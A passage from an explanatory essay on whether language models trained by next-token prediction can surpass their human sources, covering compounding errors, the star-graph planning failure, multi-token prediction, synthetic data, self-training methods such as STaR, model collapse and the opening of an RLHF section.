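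A model that imitates a weak player can therefore retain most of the information it needs to play well. But Jiao and colleagues used only positions in which Maia-2 already found the best move when imitating strong players. The ability they recovered was within the range of the training data, whereas Sutskever's argument is about going beyond that range.

The closest evidence for going beyond the data comes from Decision Transformer, a model trained to predict records of behaviour together with how well each attempt went. Zhang and colleagues note that its developers could prompt it to perform better than the best attempt in its training data. However, its prompts specified a measured score, whereas a word such as "wise" in ordinary text mostly reflects what readers and writers think of someone, which is the problem the objection raises.

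Chess ratings do measure success, so a similar test would be possible with Maia-3, a successor to Maia-2. Its rating input moves along a straight line between a weak and a strong setting, and could be set higher than any human rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) varied the input from 700 to 2500 and found that the computation behind a move shifted towards later layers as the rating rose. These ratings were all within the range of the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a setting above that range would produce better chess or just unusual moves.

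### Errors that nearly everyone makes

Cunningham points out that "superhuman" can mean beating the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, or the best person on each question. He thinks reducing noise and combining expertise can easily achieve the first three. Beating the best person on every question requires something more, such as filling gaps between what different people know.

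Averaging removes lapses of attention and personal quirks, which even the best player in a dataset has, but it keeps the errors that the whole group shares. Selection lets a predictor answer questions on more subjects than one person could study, but its answers are still only as good as those of the people who write about each subject. Combining lets it draw conclusions from facts spread across more texts than any one person has read, although if one of those facts is a common misconception, the conclusion will usually be wrong too.

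None of these routes reliably corrects an error that nearly everyone makes, and drawing more samples from the model does not help either. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared language models with human annotators at estimating how groups such as women or non-binary people would judge a text. The models had much lower error than the annotators, but raising the temperature changed that error little. The answers became more varied, but their errors remained correlated, so averaging the answers could not cancel the errors they shared.

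A model has the best chance of correcting an error that everyone shares when people have accurately recorded what happened despite misunderstanding it. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations that contain a pattern no astronomer has noticed. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should give the same wrong answer an astronomer would. If the prompt is instead the beginning of an observation report, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is the planet's actual position, and a model that had learned the pattern could get it right. Asking for a wise astronomer's answer might therefore work worse than asking for a routine record. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had outperformed people in this way.

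## Where next-token training fails: copied prefixes, compounding errors and missing reasoning

A predictor can outperform its sources only if training makes it accurate and it can write a long answer without going wrong. Critics of next-token prediction doubt that either condition is met.

### Errors that accumulate

The best-known criticism comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. Suppose a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, independently of what came before. The probability that all n tokens of an answer are right is then

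P(all correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 1% and n = 500, the chance of getting every token right is 0.7%. Better models only postpone the problem to longer outputs. For an even chance of getting all 500 tokens right, e must be about 0.14%, and for 50,000 tokens it must be about 0.0014%.

The formula treats every error as permanent. That is reasonable if only one answer is acceptable, token for token, but not if a model can notice a mistake and redo the step. Suppose the model still goes wrong 1% of the time, but after an error it has a probability c of getting back on track at each later token. The probability that it is on track after n tokens is

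P(on track) = c / (e + c) + [e / (e + c)] × (1 − e − c)ⁿ

With c = 0 this reduces to LeCun's formula. With c = 0.2 it levels off at 95%, however long the answer gets.

The exponential decline returns if some errors are permanent. If one error in a hundred is permanent, the chance of avoiding a permanent error is 95% over 500 tokens but 0.7% over 50,000. So a model that can correct errors can write much longer answers, but how much longer depends on how rare the permanent errors are.

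The assumption of independence is doubtful too. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that one error makes others more likely, because the model then has to continue a text unlike the correct one. This would make long answers even less reliable than LeCun's formula implies. But the damage depends on the task. A paraphrase of the right answer is harmless, and a mistake in computer code often affects only the code near it, whereas a bad line can spoil a whole poem. Majumdar also argues that checking the output at intervals can slow the decline in reliability.

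If each token had a 1% chance of being a permanent error, the chance of completing a 10,000-token task would be about 2 in 10⁴⁴. A 2026 model that completes a programming task of that length therefore can't be making permanent errors at anything like that rate. It may have made few errors, made mostly harmless ones, or corrected them after running a test. Even if it corrected them, it didn't necessarily learn to do so from next-token prediction, because developers now also train leading models on rewards.

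LeCun's criticism is mainly about sampling. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that his argument assumes the model has already learned to predict each token accurately. Such a model may have learned a good plan but fail to carry it out. A program that checks the output and backtracks after an error could recover the plan without retraining.

### A puzzle that next-token training fails to teach

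Bachmann and Nagarajan think training itself has a deeper problem. The model always sees the true preceding tokens instead of its own output, a procedure known as teacher forcing. They argue that in some tasks these tokens reveal so much of the answer that the model learns to copy from them and never learns to solve the problem.

Their example is a path-finding puzzle on a star-shaped graph. Several paths lead out from a central start node, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. A small version might look like this:

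31→44, 12→50, 7→31, 3→28, 12→7, 50→3; start 12, goal 28

The answer is 12, 50, 3, 28. The easiest way to find it is to work backwards. Only 3 leads to 28, only 50 leads to 3, and only 12 leads to 50, so the first step from 12 must be to 50.

Teacher forcing splits the answer into separate predictions:

1. Given 12, the model must predict 50. Two connections leave 12, so it has to know which path reaches the goal.
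2. Given 12 and 50, it must predict 3. Only one connection starts at 50, so it can look up the answer.
3. Given 12, 50 and 3, it can look up 28 in the same way.

The lookup is simple, so the model learns it quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model can predict the later nodes by lookup, it needs to learn to work backwards only to predict the first node.

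Learning from the first node alone is very hard. To predict it, the model must chain several operations correctly, and one wrong operation leads to an arbitrary node. With ten candidate operations at each of five steps, there would be 100,000 possible chains, and a chain with four correct steps would do no better than one with none.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. GPT-Mini is a small transformer they trained from scratch, GPT-2 large is a transformer that was already pretrained, and Mamba has a different architecture. The table shows how often each model wrote the whole path correctly when every path had five nodes, counting the start.

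| Training method | Model | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (choosing a path at random) | – | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard | GPT-Mini | 49.8% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Standard | GPT-2 large | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| Standard | Mamba | 48.5% | 20.2% | 9.3% |
| Teacherless | GPT-Mini | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacherless | GPT-2 large | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Teacherless | Mamba | 0% | 0% | 0% |
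| Reversed | GPT-Mini | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Reversed | GPT-2 large | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Reversed | Mamba | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

After standard training, all three models performed roughly at chance. Reversed training also uses teacher forcing, but the model writes the path from the goal back to the start, so it can find each node with a simple lookup. Its success shows that these architectures can learn to trace the path backwards. Teacherless training replaces the revealed part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model must predict the whole path from the prompt alone. This worked for GPT-2 large on these graphs, although it failed on paths of 20 nodes. The smaller models usually couldn't fit even the training data this way.

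Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers gave the models a random neighbour of the start as the first step, the models followed that path to its end at least 96% of the time on the graphs in the table, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node, its accuracy stayed at chance, so the first node is hard to learn even when there is nothing to copy. The cheat therefore seems to harm learning by using up the training signal from the later nodes.

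Planning would still lower the loss here. With two paths, it would reduce the loss on the first node from one bit, which is what guessing gives, to zero. But training proceeds by small improvements, and no series of them seems to lead from guessing to planning. Better sampling can't fix this, because the model has never learned which path is right.

### How general the failure is

Other researchers have reproduced the result. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that a model memorised the first nodes of its training graphs but remained at chance on new ones. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy on a two-path graph stayed at 50% however much data they used. Adding an output that predicted one extra token ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 training examples.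 All the models wrote one token at a time during testing, so the difference came from training.

Huang and colleagues also tried a tree that branches at every node, where the model can't find the next step by lookup. Without that cheat, next-token training began to work and improved with more data and larger models. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so preventing the cheat is only part of its benefit. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the researchers proved that predicting an extra token gives the first layer its own training signal. That layer learns to find the goal, and the second layer learns to find the node before the goal.

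The benefit varied greatly between more realistic puzzles. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 60% to 65%. In a logic puzzle where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a set of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%. Developers already use multi-token prediction in some large models, including DeepSeek-V3.

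Multi-token prediction has drawbacks, and it isn't the only remedy. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes training a model to predict its own next internal state. This method solved every star graph in the paper's tests, while multi-token prediction and two other methods did not. The paper also reports cases where those three methods made models worse at predicting the next token. Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, solved the star-graph puzzle in some training runs and stalled in others in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026).

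Models can learn some planning from next-token training, however. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, trained models to give only the first node of a path, varying how many steps they had to look ahead. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, the length of the shortest paths Bachmann and Nagarajan used. Fine-tuned GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These are the greatest depths at which the models did detectably better than chance, so the models may still have made many mistakes at those depths.

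Scaling up helped only a little, but changing the data helped much more. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training included short problems as well as long ones. The models could learn a short chain and then extend it. So the objective and the data together cause this failure, and changing either can prevent it.

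Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models and don't know whether ordinary text generation suffers from the same problem. Planning should be easier to learn from ordinary text than from their puzzle, because ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, often with explanations of how to solve them.

### Planning something new

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that teacher forcing also makes it harder for models to learn to write stories. A novelist may decide on a plot twist before writing the chapters that prepare for it. A model trained on the novel in order can predict the twist from those chapters, so it may never learn how the twist shaped them.

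Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested a simplified version of this idea with four artificial tasks. In two, models learned a network from examples and then had to produce new combinations of its nodes, either two "siblings" followed by their shared parent or three nodes all connected to one another. In the other two, models had to write scrambled lists of connections that formed a circle or a line when put in order. The score was the share of outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

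In the sibling task, a model names two children of the same parent, then the parent. Suppose there are 100 parents with 50 children each. A model that picked the parent first, as a joke writer thinks of the punchline before the setup, would only need to learn the 5,000 links between parents and children. But the parent comes last in the text, where the model can work it out from the two children it has just seen. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to predict the second child directly from the first, which takes on the order of 250,000 examples, one for each ordered pair of siblings. They expect next-token training to catch up with enough data, so this claim is weaker than the one about star graphs.

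Gemma, a pretrained model with two billion parameters, improved on all four tasks when fine-tuned with a mixture of teacherless and ordinary training. Its scores rose nearly fivefold on the two tasks that used a network of connections. With ordinary training alone, Gemma lost points mostly by repeating its training examples. Teacherless training helped smaller transformers much less, and sometimes not at all. However, a small diffusion model scored up to five times as high as a next-token transformer of similar size.

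To produce variety, the researchers also put a random string in front of each training example, then prompted the trained model with new random strings. The outputs varied even when the program always chose the most likely token, and the method worked at least as well as ordinary temperature sampling. Perhaps the random string fixes one idea at the start, so the model doesn't have to keep track of many possible ideas while choosing each token. Nagarajan and colleagues say they don't fully understand why it works.

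They also say that their tasks cover only a small part of creativity, and that a method that works on them may not work on harder ones. The random strings require special training, and in some experiments their advantage depended on a common sampling setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Results on real text were modest. When larger GPT-2 models summarised news articles, multi-token training made the summaries slightly more varied at the same quality on one dataset, but not consistently on another.

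Nagarajan and colleagues also claim that failure on such minimal tasks guarantees failure on more complex ones. This seems too strong, because human writing includes outlines, drafts and discussions of how plots work, and the artificial tasks include none of these. The researchers did not test models that write out a plan first, although they doubt that this would search a large space of ideas efficiently.

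There has been little independent follow-up. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) uses the four tasks to study another way of steering generation, and warns that models may overfit on the sibling and triangle tasks. Aditi Raghunathan, one of the original researchers, repeats the findings in *Visual General Intelligence* (2026) to argue for testing creativity in visual models.

### Reasoning that never reached the page

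People who publish a calculation, a program or a novel usually leave out most of the work behind it. *Process vs. Product*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, argues that language models were bad at complex tasks because they were trained on finished books and working code, but not on the editing and debugging that produced them. In the author's test, GPT-4 got 3523 times 5573 wrong in all ten attempts.

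The omission matters because a transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, however hard the next token is to predict. A person multiplying these numbers on paper works out 16 single-digit products and adds them up. If the training text gives only the question and the answer, 19,633,679, the model must do equivalent work before it writes the first digit. Including the working lets the model spread the computation over many tokens, each requiring only a small step.

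Xu and colleagues found a large difference of this kind on star graphs. After only 20 training updates, models trained to write out the path backwards before answering solved problems that required looking 20 steps ahead.

Written steps could help by giving the model more computation or by showing it what to do, and the second seems to matter more on these graphs. Small transformers can look 15 steps ahead without writing anything if their training starts with easier problems, so a lack of computation can't explain why one of them stopped at three. Xu and colleagues also taught their small transformer to write out the steps, then gradually removed them from the training data, after which it could look six steps ahead on two-path graphs without writing anything. Computation must still become the limit eventually, because a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps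 in sequence.

In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023), Eran Malach proved that next-token prediction can learn any function a computer can calculate efficiently, provided that the training text contains the right intermediate steps. This holds even for very simple predictors, because a complex function can be broken into simple steps.

For instance, suppose each training example is a random string of 100 zeros and ones, followed by a label for whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The model isn't told which positions count. If it is wrong about any of them, its predictions are no better than chance, so training gives no sign that it is getting close. Now suppose the text also shows, after each digit, whether the count so far is odd or even. Whenever a digit is one, the running result changes if that position counts and stays the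 same if it doesn't. About a dozen examples would usually be enough to show which positions count.

Malach's theorem is consistent with the failure on star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan explain that the model needs to work backwards before it gives the first node, but their training text doesn't show that work. The theorem therefore suggests that missing reasoning is a problem with the data, and that the same objective would work if the training text included the steps.

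Some human text does contain them, such as worked examples in textbooks and forum threads about debugging. Developers can also record more of the process. *Process vs. Product* describes a Google tool that learned from the sequence of edits programmers made, not just from their finished code. Starting from an empty file, it wrote a basic working program and then added features one at a time, much as a programmer would. But the recordings left out what the programmers were thinking between edits.

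The post also expressed doubt that language models would learn to write out their reasoning on complex tasks without separate training for each kind of task. Leading models now routinely write long chains of reasoning, but developers have trained them to do so with model-written examples and rewards. Their success therefore doesn't show that ordinary human text contains enough reasoning for models to learn this skill.

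Malach's theorem does not settle the human-ceiling claim either. Someone has to know a method before they can write out its steps. A model that learns the method may apply it to new problems faster or more reliably than its teachers, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to discover a method that nobody has written down.

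## What synthetic data adds to human text, and what it cannot add

When human text leaves out the reasoning behind an answer, developers can have a model write it. A second model trained on that output might seem to gain nothing it couldn't have learned from the original text, since everything the first model writes comes from its own training.

### How machine-written text gets into training

Some machine-written text enters training data by accident. Language models learn largely from crawls of the public web, and since 2022 people have published more and more pages that a model wrote or revised. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between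 early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so the researchers used pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors wrongly flagged human text.

This figure is a share of pages, not of tokens, and it includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. The share in a model's training data will differ, because developers filter the crawls. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, for the most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was 27.5% for the least linked, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer who favours established sites will therefore collect less AI text, but still some. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that over 5% of newly created English Wikipedia articles may be AI-generated. Choosing pages for their usefulness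 may not help much either. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), a detector classified as AI-generated 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in June 2026.

Developers also add machine-written text on purpose, for example by having a model rewrite web pages as clearer prose or as questions and answers. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of training text and usually got the best results when rewritten pages made up about 30% of it. Commercial developers may use more or less.

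Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. In its original form, the student trains on the usual cross-entropy loss, but the target is the teacher's probabilities instead of the actual next word. If a web page continues "She poured the milk into the" with "cup", the text gives the student only "cup" as a target, while a teacher might assign 0.7 to "cup", 0.2 to "bowl" and 0.1 to "jug".

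More often, the student trains on text that the teacher generated. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, gives the size of OpenThoughts 3, a dataset of model-written reasoning, as about 10 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the amount of text the K2 Team used for pretraining, but developers use such datasets for fine-tuning, which needs far less text. A student can also train entirely on teacher-generated text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pretrained small models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple stories, all written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

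A student model trained only on its teacher's text gets no training on its own mistakes, so it may not learn to recover from them. In a newer form of distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. In imitation learning theory, a student that errs on a fraction ε of steps can accumulate a total error that grows as εL² over L steps if it was trained only on its teacher's steps. If the teacher also corrected the student's own steps, the total error grows as εL. Lambert cautions that these bounds apply to language models only by analogy. He lists Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose developers have used new forms of distillation.

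Finally, a model can train on its own outputs once they have been checked. In one experiment, *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned a model only on the acceptable reasoning it had written, which covered 86.7% of the training questions.

### Where new information could come from

Suppose a generator learned about the world, W, only from its training text, D, and then writes synthetic text, S, with no other input. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, says that

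I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The generator's unfiltered output therefore contains nothing about the world beyond what its training text contained. The rest is noise from sampling. If the training text never mentions where someone was born, the generator can invent a birthplace, but a student that learns it has learned a guess.

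The inequality rules out less than it seems to, because it compares the synthetic text with the generator's training data, which the student's developer may not have. For example, the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* says that OpenAI has deleted GPT-3's original training data, so GPT-3's outputs may reflect books that a later model was never trained on. People also paste private documents into prompts, and some of the documents' contents end up in the model's output.

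The inequality also doesn't account for the computation needed to use information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so a list of best moves adds no information to the rules. But working out those moves takes an enormous amount of computation, which a model trained on the list doesn't have to repeat. The same is true of a worked multiplication or a proof. A real model can therefore learn a great deal from examples that a reasoner with unlimited time could work out for itself.

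Synthetic data can add information about the world only if something outside the generator responds to its output. A person's choice of the best of 1,024 samples conveys up to 10 bits, and a test that accepts 20% of a model's attempts conveys an average of 0.72 bits per verdict. AI-written web pages are partly filtered in this way, since people decide which outputs to publish and correct some of the errors. But people may publish what they like instead of what is true, and filtering by preference scores has the same weakness.

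### Training on answers that pass a check

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 1,000 maths problems on any one try. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in eight independent tries is

1 − 0.8⁸ = 0.83

So 8,000 attempts should produce about 1,600 correct answers, covering about 830 of the problems. A verifier, in this case a program with the answer key, discards the rest. The developer then trains the model on the correct answers by ordinary next-token prediction. If p(y | x) was the model's probability of writing answer y to problem x, the probability of y in the filtered text is

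q(y | x) = p(y | x) / P(correct | x)

for correct answers and zero for wrong ones. Here P(correct | x) is 0.2, so each correct answer becomes five times as likely. A model that learned these probabilities exactly would solve the problems on the first try. It might do so by memorising the answers, so the real test is whether its single-try rate also rises on new problems.

Filtering can succeed where lowering the temperature fails. In the earlier example, half of the players' moves were the same mistake and 30% were the best move, so a temperature near zero made the model choose the mistake almost every time. A verifier that identifies good moves would keep the 30% and discard the mistake. A model can therefore overcome an error that most of its sources make, if it sometimes avoids the error and the verifier can detect when it does.

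The formula only rescales probabilities that the model already had. A solution the model would write once in a billion tries almost certainly won't turn up in eight. The 83% figure also assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If the model always solved 200 of the problems and never solved the other 800, eight tries would solve only 20%, and the filtered answers would include no solutions to the hard ones.

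Repeating the process can help the model solve harder problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight tries have an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer. If training on easier problems raises that rate to 5%, the next eight tries have a 34% chance.

Zelikman and colleagues tested a loop of this kind in 2022 with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner or STaR, works as follows:

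1. The model sees a few examples of written reasoning, then writes its own reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program removes the hint from the saved text.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept, and use the resulting model for the next round.

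The table compares GPT-J's accuracy after STaR with its accuracy after two simpler methods. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and GSM8K has school maths word problems.

| Test | Prompted with examples of reasoning | Fine-tuned on answers alone | After STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |

Much of the new information came from the human-written answer keys. But fine-tuning on the same answers without reasoning helped less, so the keys alone don't explain the gain. On CommonsenseQA, STaR brought GPT-J almost level with a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times as large and scored 73.0%. Both were well below the human score of 89%. On GSM8K, GPT-J still got nearly nine out of ten problems wrong.

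The loop needs a model that can already solve some of the problems. Zelikman and colleagues could not get it started with GPT-2, even on arithmetic. The program also checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses at random among five options on the rest. Then 52% of its answers pass, and 23% of those come with bad reasoning. With only two options per question, that share would rise to 43%. Zelikman's group found that sampling at a higher temperature increased the number of lucky answers and consistently produced worse models, so extra tries help only if the check is strict enough.

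A later method, V-STaR, also uses the incorrect solutions, training a separate verifier on them alongside the correct ones. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that V-STaR improved Llama 2 models' accuracy on coding and maths tests by 4% to 17%. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the original method often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right. This may be because the filtered examples never show the model being wrong. Developers now use similar checks in reinforcement learning.

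### Imitating a chess engine

A model can also train on judgements that no person made. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* describes a chess model that learned from the engine Stockfish. For positions from 10 million Lichess games, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move and producing 15.3 billion estimates. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. To choose a move, a program runs the model on every legal move and picks the one with the best predicted result.

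The model reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, however, its rating was 2299, while Stockfish's was 2713 with the same 50 milliseconds per move. By the usual rating formula, a gap of this size means the model would score about 8% against its teacher. (The ratings against people and against programs come from different groups of opponents, so the model's 2895 doesn't mean it was stronger than Stockfish.)

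The model had no search, so it had to estimate the result of a move in a single pass, whereas Stockfish examines many possible continuations first. It also saw only the current position, not the moves that led there, so it couldn't tell when a repeated position would end the game in a draw. In overwhelmingly winning positions it sometimes failed to make progress, because several moves looked equally good and it had no memory of its plan. The rating of 2895 includes a little help with these problems, since the researchers added a rule to reduce repetitions and let Stockfish choose between the model's top moves once the game was clearly won.

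Memorisation can't explain the result, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The model had learned a fast approximation of Stockfish's slow calculation. The result shows that a transformer trained only to predict can play far better than most of the people whose games supplied the positions, if what it predicts is better than their play. This isn't a counterexample to the human-ceiling claim, because Stockfish's evaluations aren't human writing, but it does suggest that the limit comes from the source of the training data rather than from prediction itself. Stockfish seems to have limited this model too, since the model fell short of it, and according to the paper, this kind of training is unlikely to take a model far beyond its teacher.

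### Training on unchecked output

When models train on the unchecked output of earlier models, errors can build up from one model to the next. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this "model collapse". In this account, models first lose rare events, and later their outputs grow more alike until they bear little resemblance to the original data.

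A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, provides a simple example. Draw 100 values from one with a variance of 1, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 values from that, and repeat. The standard fit finds the mean of the sample and averages the squared distances from it. This makes the variance slightly too small, because the sample's own mean is closer to the sampled values than the true mean is. The average variance after k rounds with n values each is

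(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100 and k = 100, this gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of the original variance.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias and keeps the average variance at 1. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in a typical run still shrinks towards zero. Such a run keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds, and the average stays at 1 because a few runs end up with a very large variance. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves a similar result for a version in which the mean is known. Almost every run eventually loses its variance, while the average squared error grows without limit. The paper also shows that drawing enough additional samples in each round can keep this error bounded.

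Rare words disappear in much the same way. Suresh and colleagues study a model that records only how often each word occurs and generates a new corpus of the same size in every round. They prove that a word with λ occurrences in the original corpus has a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k) of surviving k rounds. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Under their bounds, a word that occurred once in a large corpus has at most about a 3% chance of surviving that long. So even if no one checks the generated text, common words would take many rounds to vanish, but a fact found on only one page could be lost after the first.

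Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of text, had it write a replacement for the whole collection, trained the next model on that replacement, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting the original text. By the fifth, the model was continuing a passage about medieval church towers with a remark about translation into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, the decline was minor. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so this method probably caused some of the narrowing.

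### Keeping the original text

Developers rarely throw away their old data, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue that keeping it stops models from getting worse as they train on earlier models' output. They trained a series of small language models on TinyStories and had each one write a new dataset of the same size for the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on test stories rose from round to round. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of text doesn't fully explain this, because models trained on an entirely synthetic dataset that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly.

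They explain the difference with a simpler case, in which each round fits a straight-line relationship to data that the previous fit generated. Relative to the error of the first fit, the squared error after n rounds grows roughly as follows:

- new data replace the old: 1 + 1 + 1 + … + 1 = n
- new data replace the old, but the dataset grows: 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
- new data join the old: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

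After 100 rounds these sums are 100, 5.2 and 1.6. The last never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are. At round i, the newest data make up 1/i of the total, so they contribute only 1/i² to the squared error.

This shows that the error stops growing, but *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained on real data alone. In an experiment with images, Gerstgrasser and colleagues themselves found that the error kept rising slowly even when they retained the original data. The original data protect later models by giving them continued access to the distribution they are supposed to learn. These data don't have to be human-written, since language models wrote TinyStories.

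Real pretraining differs from both experiments because developers choose what to generate and how much of it to use. Kang and colleagues compared several options, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate the text. When there was plenty of training data, models trained on one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on web pages. Training only on textbook-style chapters composed by the generator did notably worse.

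The difference between the two kinds of synthetic text makes sense if the useful information comes from people. A rewritten page keeps most of the information its author put in it, whereas a chapter composed from an outline depends on what the generator learned in training. Another experiment in the same study fits this explanation. A generator with 8 billion parameters produced better rewrites than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. If rewriting mainly improves the presentation, the additional information a larger generator has learned may add little.

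The web pages in the comparison were unfiltered, so some of the benefit may come from improvements that a good filter would also have made. The study also measured loss rather than performance on tasks, and covered only one round of generation. A generator might also add benchmark questions to the text, but *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found no increase in such leaks. It flagged an average of 735 documents per billion tokens in its rewritten text for overlaps with test questions, compared with 841 in the source.

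Poor synthetic text may do more damage to larger models. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes an experiment in which 90% of the training text came from DistilGPT-2, a weak generator. Among three small models, the larger ones fell further behind versions trained only on real text, at least with small and medium amounts of training. When the amount of real text was fixed, however, pretraining on good synthetic text before the real text lowered the loss. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of synthetic text hurt larger models more. Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether this holds for leading models.

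### What a base model has now learned from

Developers such as the K2 Team know that their base models are not pure predictors, because they added synthetic text on purpose. Developers who didn't add any still can't be sure that their models are pure predictors. *SynthSentry* (2026) argues that researchers must assume any large web crawl is contaminated with synthetic text to an unknown degree.

Synthetic data changes what a base model's abilities are evidence for. If a base model had solved a hard maths problem in 2020 by writing out the steps, that would have been good evidence that predicting human text can teach this kind of reasoning. A base model released in 2026 may instead have learned it from another model's solutions, where that model had been trained on rewards or a verifier had selected the solutions. The base model was trained only on next-token prediction, but it could still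 have picked up the results of other kinds of training from the text.

The presence of synthetic text in a model's training data doesn't show that an ability came from it. A base model might have learned the same skill from textbooks and forum threads, and testing the finished model can't distinguish between these explanations. Filtering out AI text only partly solves the problem, because detectors make mistakes and can't identify text by people who learned a solution from a chatbot. Developers can still train something close to a pure predictor on text from before 2022, but they have to give up nearly everything people have written since.

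## How reward models and human feedback replace the prediction target

Adding synthetic text changes the data a model learns to predict, but the model still learns by matching text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the training target. The model writes its own answers, and training makes an answer more likely if people would prefer it to the alternatives, even if nobody has written anything like it.

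### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the process:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by ordinary next-token prediction. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
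2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons.
3. The team fitted a reward model to the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number.
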